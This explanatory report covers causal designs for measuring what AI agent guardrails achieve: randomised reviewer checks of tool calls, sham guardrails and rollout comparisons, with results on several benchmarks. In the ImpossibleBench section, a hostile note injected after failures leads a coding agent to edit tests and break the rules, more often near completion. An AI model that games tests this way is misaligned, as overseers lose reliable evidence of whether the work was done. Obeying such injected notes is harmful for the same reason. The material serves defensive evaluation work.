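Researchers can also randomise whether the guardrail is on each time the agent proposes an action. The idea comes from micro-randomised trials of health apps, in which researchers may randomise the same person hundreds or thousands of times, according to *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019).

The probability does not have to be one half. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes use 0.1 or 0.9 to protect participants, although this makes the estimate less precise. If a company reviews 90% of actions instead of 50%, it needs about 2.8 times as many decisions for the same precision.

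In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) applied this design to AI agents. Whenever an agent reached an eligible point, such as a proposed tool call, their software recorded the proposal, then sent it for review with probability one half and otherwise let it run. Each eligible point in a run got its own random draw. All their results come from benchmark runs, not live deployments.

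Their notation is:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H_t | Everything recorded up to decision point t, including the proposed action |
| A_t | 1 if the action gets a review, 0 if it does not |
| Y | Outcome at the end of the session, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| G | A group of decision points, such as all proposed order cancellations |
| π | A rule for deciding which actions get a review |

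They define the "blip" as the effect of one review on the final outcome, when later reviews follow the rule π:

b(h; π) = E[Y_t(1; π) − Y_t(0; π) | H_t = h]

E means the average, and the two Y terms are the final outcomes with and without a review at point t, after the same history h. From the blip they build three quantities:

- **Blip with randomised continuation, τ(G; g):** the average blip over the points in G when later reviews remain random (g is the random rule).
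- **Blip with no-treatment continuation, τ(G; 0):** the average blip over the same points when no later action gets a review.
- **Policy gain, Δ(G) = V(π_G) − V(π_0):** the average outcome when every action in G gets a review and no other action does, minus the average outcome with no reviews at all.

An invented example shows how far these quantities can differ. Every session contains two order cancellations and succeeds only if at least one is reviewed. Reviewing the first raises the success rate by 50 points if the second has a 50% chance of being reviewed, and by 100 points if the second is never reviewed. Reviewing the second helps only in the half of sessions where the first was not reviewed, so it adds 50 points on average. τ(G; g) is therefore 50 points, τ(G; 0) is 75 and Δ(G) is 100. A company that wants to know what its guardrail achieves needs the policy gain, Δ(G).

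### Assumptions behind the three estimates

All three quantities depend on four assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded session is what would have happened under the reviews it received.
- **Sequential exchangeability:** given the history, the choice to review is unrelated to how the session would turn out. The random draw guarantees this.
- **Positivity:** every choice needed to evaluate the rule has some chance of occurring.
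- **No interference:** reviews in one session do not affect other sessions.

To estimate τ(G; g), Sawarni and colleagues compare reviewed with unreviewed points and use predicted outcomes to reduce noise. Because they set the review probability themselves, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few sessions happen to follow the rule in question. With ten eligible points, only about one session in a thousand goes entirely without review. The researchers therefore add a model in which the blip depends on features such as the proposed tool and earlier errors. They then correct each session's outcome:

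V(π) = average of [Y + sum over t of (π(H_t) − A_t) × b(H_t; π)]

Here π(H_t) is 1 if the rule requires a review and 0 otherwise. The formula adds the effect of each required review that was randomly skipped, and subtracts the effect of each review that took place without being required. If the model of the blip is wrong, the estimates and their intervals can be wrong too.

### Results on three benchmarks

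In τ-bench Retail, an agent handles orders for simulated customers. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed the agent's proposed tool calls and could approve them, replace them or suggest a question for the customer. When the agent ran on GPT-5 nano, reviews raised task success both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The effect was clearly positive for order cancellations and item changes, but uncertain for payment changes. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect of reviewing read calls was close to zero, although reviewing calls for account details helped.

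The researchers also checked their model by running nine selective review rules directly, with 456 runs each, and comparing the gains with the model's estimates from 2,280 randomised sessions. The results supported the model on this benchmark, since both methods gave a positive gain for every rule and the direct estimate fell inside the model's 95% interval for eight of the nine.

ToolSandbox simulates a phone, and its score measures how closely the agent meets the task's requirements. With GPT-5 nano, reviewing all time and calculation calls raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8), and reviewing calls that construct a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Such results are suggestions for further tests because the researchers examined 49 groups without correcting for multiple comparisons. Two or three groups would probably seem to have an effect even if reviews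 did nothing.

In ImpossibleBench, the random intervention was an attack instead of a review. After a failed attempt at a coding problem, the agent, running on Qwen3.5 Flash, received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. These are the estimated increases in rule violations from the hostile note:

| Situation | Increase, in percentage points | 95% interval |
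|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth, with one attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than 50% of tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% but not all tests passing | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The agent seems easier to corrupt when it is close to finishing. There is weaker evidence that it also becomes easier to corrupt as attempts run out. If the first two estimates are independent, chance could explain the gap between them (p = 0.09).

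A company could use the same design to find out which actions most need review. It would need far more data to measure incidents, because at a rate of one incident per thousand sessions, 2,280 sessions would contain only about two incidents. Sawarni and colleagues also used fairly small models, and reviews may help less when the agent is as capable as the reviewer.

### What a sham guardrail isolates

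A warning both interrupts the agent and gives it information, so if agents do better with warnings, the interruption alone might be the reason. To test this, a sham guardrail can fire at the same moments but give only generic advice. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a similar control in a study of politicians. Some received a letter warning that fact-checkers could expose false statements, and others received a neutral letter that mentioned only the study.

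Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, tested a sham on agents doing command-line tasks. Their real policies gave specific instructions in situations that had led to failures before. For example, if an agent was about to stop while its server would shut down with the session, the policy told it to restart the server separately and test it again. On the 14 tasks that the policies covered, with two attempts per task in each group, the results were:

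| Group | Attempts passed, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Real policy | 17 |
| No policy | 11 |
| Sham at the same moments | 10 |
| Instruction to verify the result | 11 |
| Instruction to reconsider | 12 |

The real policy beat the sham by 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7 to 46 and p = 0.061. Agarwal and Jain call the effect large but not settled. They resampled tasks to get the interval, and randomly reversed the sign of each task's difference to get the p-value. With only 14 tasks, the two methods can disagree, which is why the interval excludes zero although p is above 0.05.

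The sham divides the total effect into two parts:

real − none = (real − sham) + (sham − none)

21.4 points = 25.0 points − 3.6 points

The gain therefore seems to come from the content of the instructions rather than the interruption. The agents also took the intended corrective step more often with the real policy (22 of 24 attempts) than with the sham (13 of 24) or with neither (11 of 24).

The study measured task success on a benchmark, not harm. The tasks came from the set that Agarwal and Jain used to develop the policies, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. Both co-founded the company that makes the software for running the policies.

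A sham would also have solved the timing problem in Deng's study of Governor, where only long sessions could receive a warning. If each session randomly receives a real or a sham warning when a rule first fires, both groups contain only sessions that lasted long enough to trigger a rule. Shams work less well for guardrails that block actions, because repeated generic refusals can leave an agent stuck. Agarwal and Jain replaced refusals with advice in their sham for that reason, so for those rules the real and sham guardrails differ in more than the content of their messages.

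### Which design fits which situation?

The way the guardrail reached customers largely determines which design a company can use:

| Situation | Design | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The company drew the rollout order at random | Stepped wedge: compare guarded and waiting customers in the same weeks | Analysing customers by the date they drew |
| The rollout came in stages, but not in random order | Difference-in-differences, with customers still waiting as the comparison | Parallel trends, and the reason some customers went first |
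| Only one deployment has the guardrail | Synthetic control, or a switchback if the company can still turn it off | Suitable donors, or carryover that fades quickly |
| Everyone got the guardrail at once | Interrupted time series, with incidents the guardrail cannot affect as a control | A stable earlier trend, and no other change that affects only the guarded incidents |

If an account manager gives a worried customer the guardrail before its randomly assigned date, the analyst should still use the assigned date. For a single deployment, a switchback is usually better than synthetic control if the company can accept periods without the guardrail, because a switchback doesn't require other customers to resemble the guarded one.

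If everyone already has the guardrail, the company can randomise the next change to its rules. That trial can show whether the new version is better without leaving any customer unprotected, but it cannot show what the original guardrail achieved.
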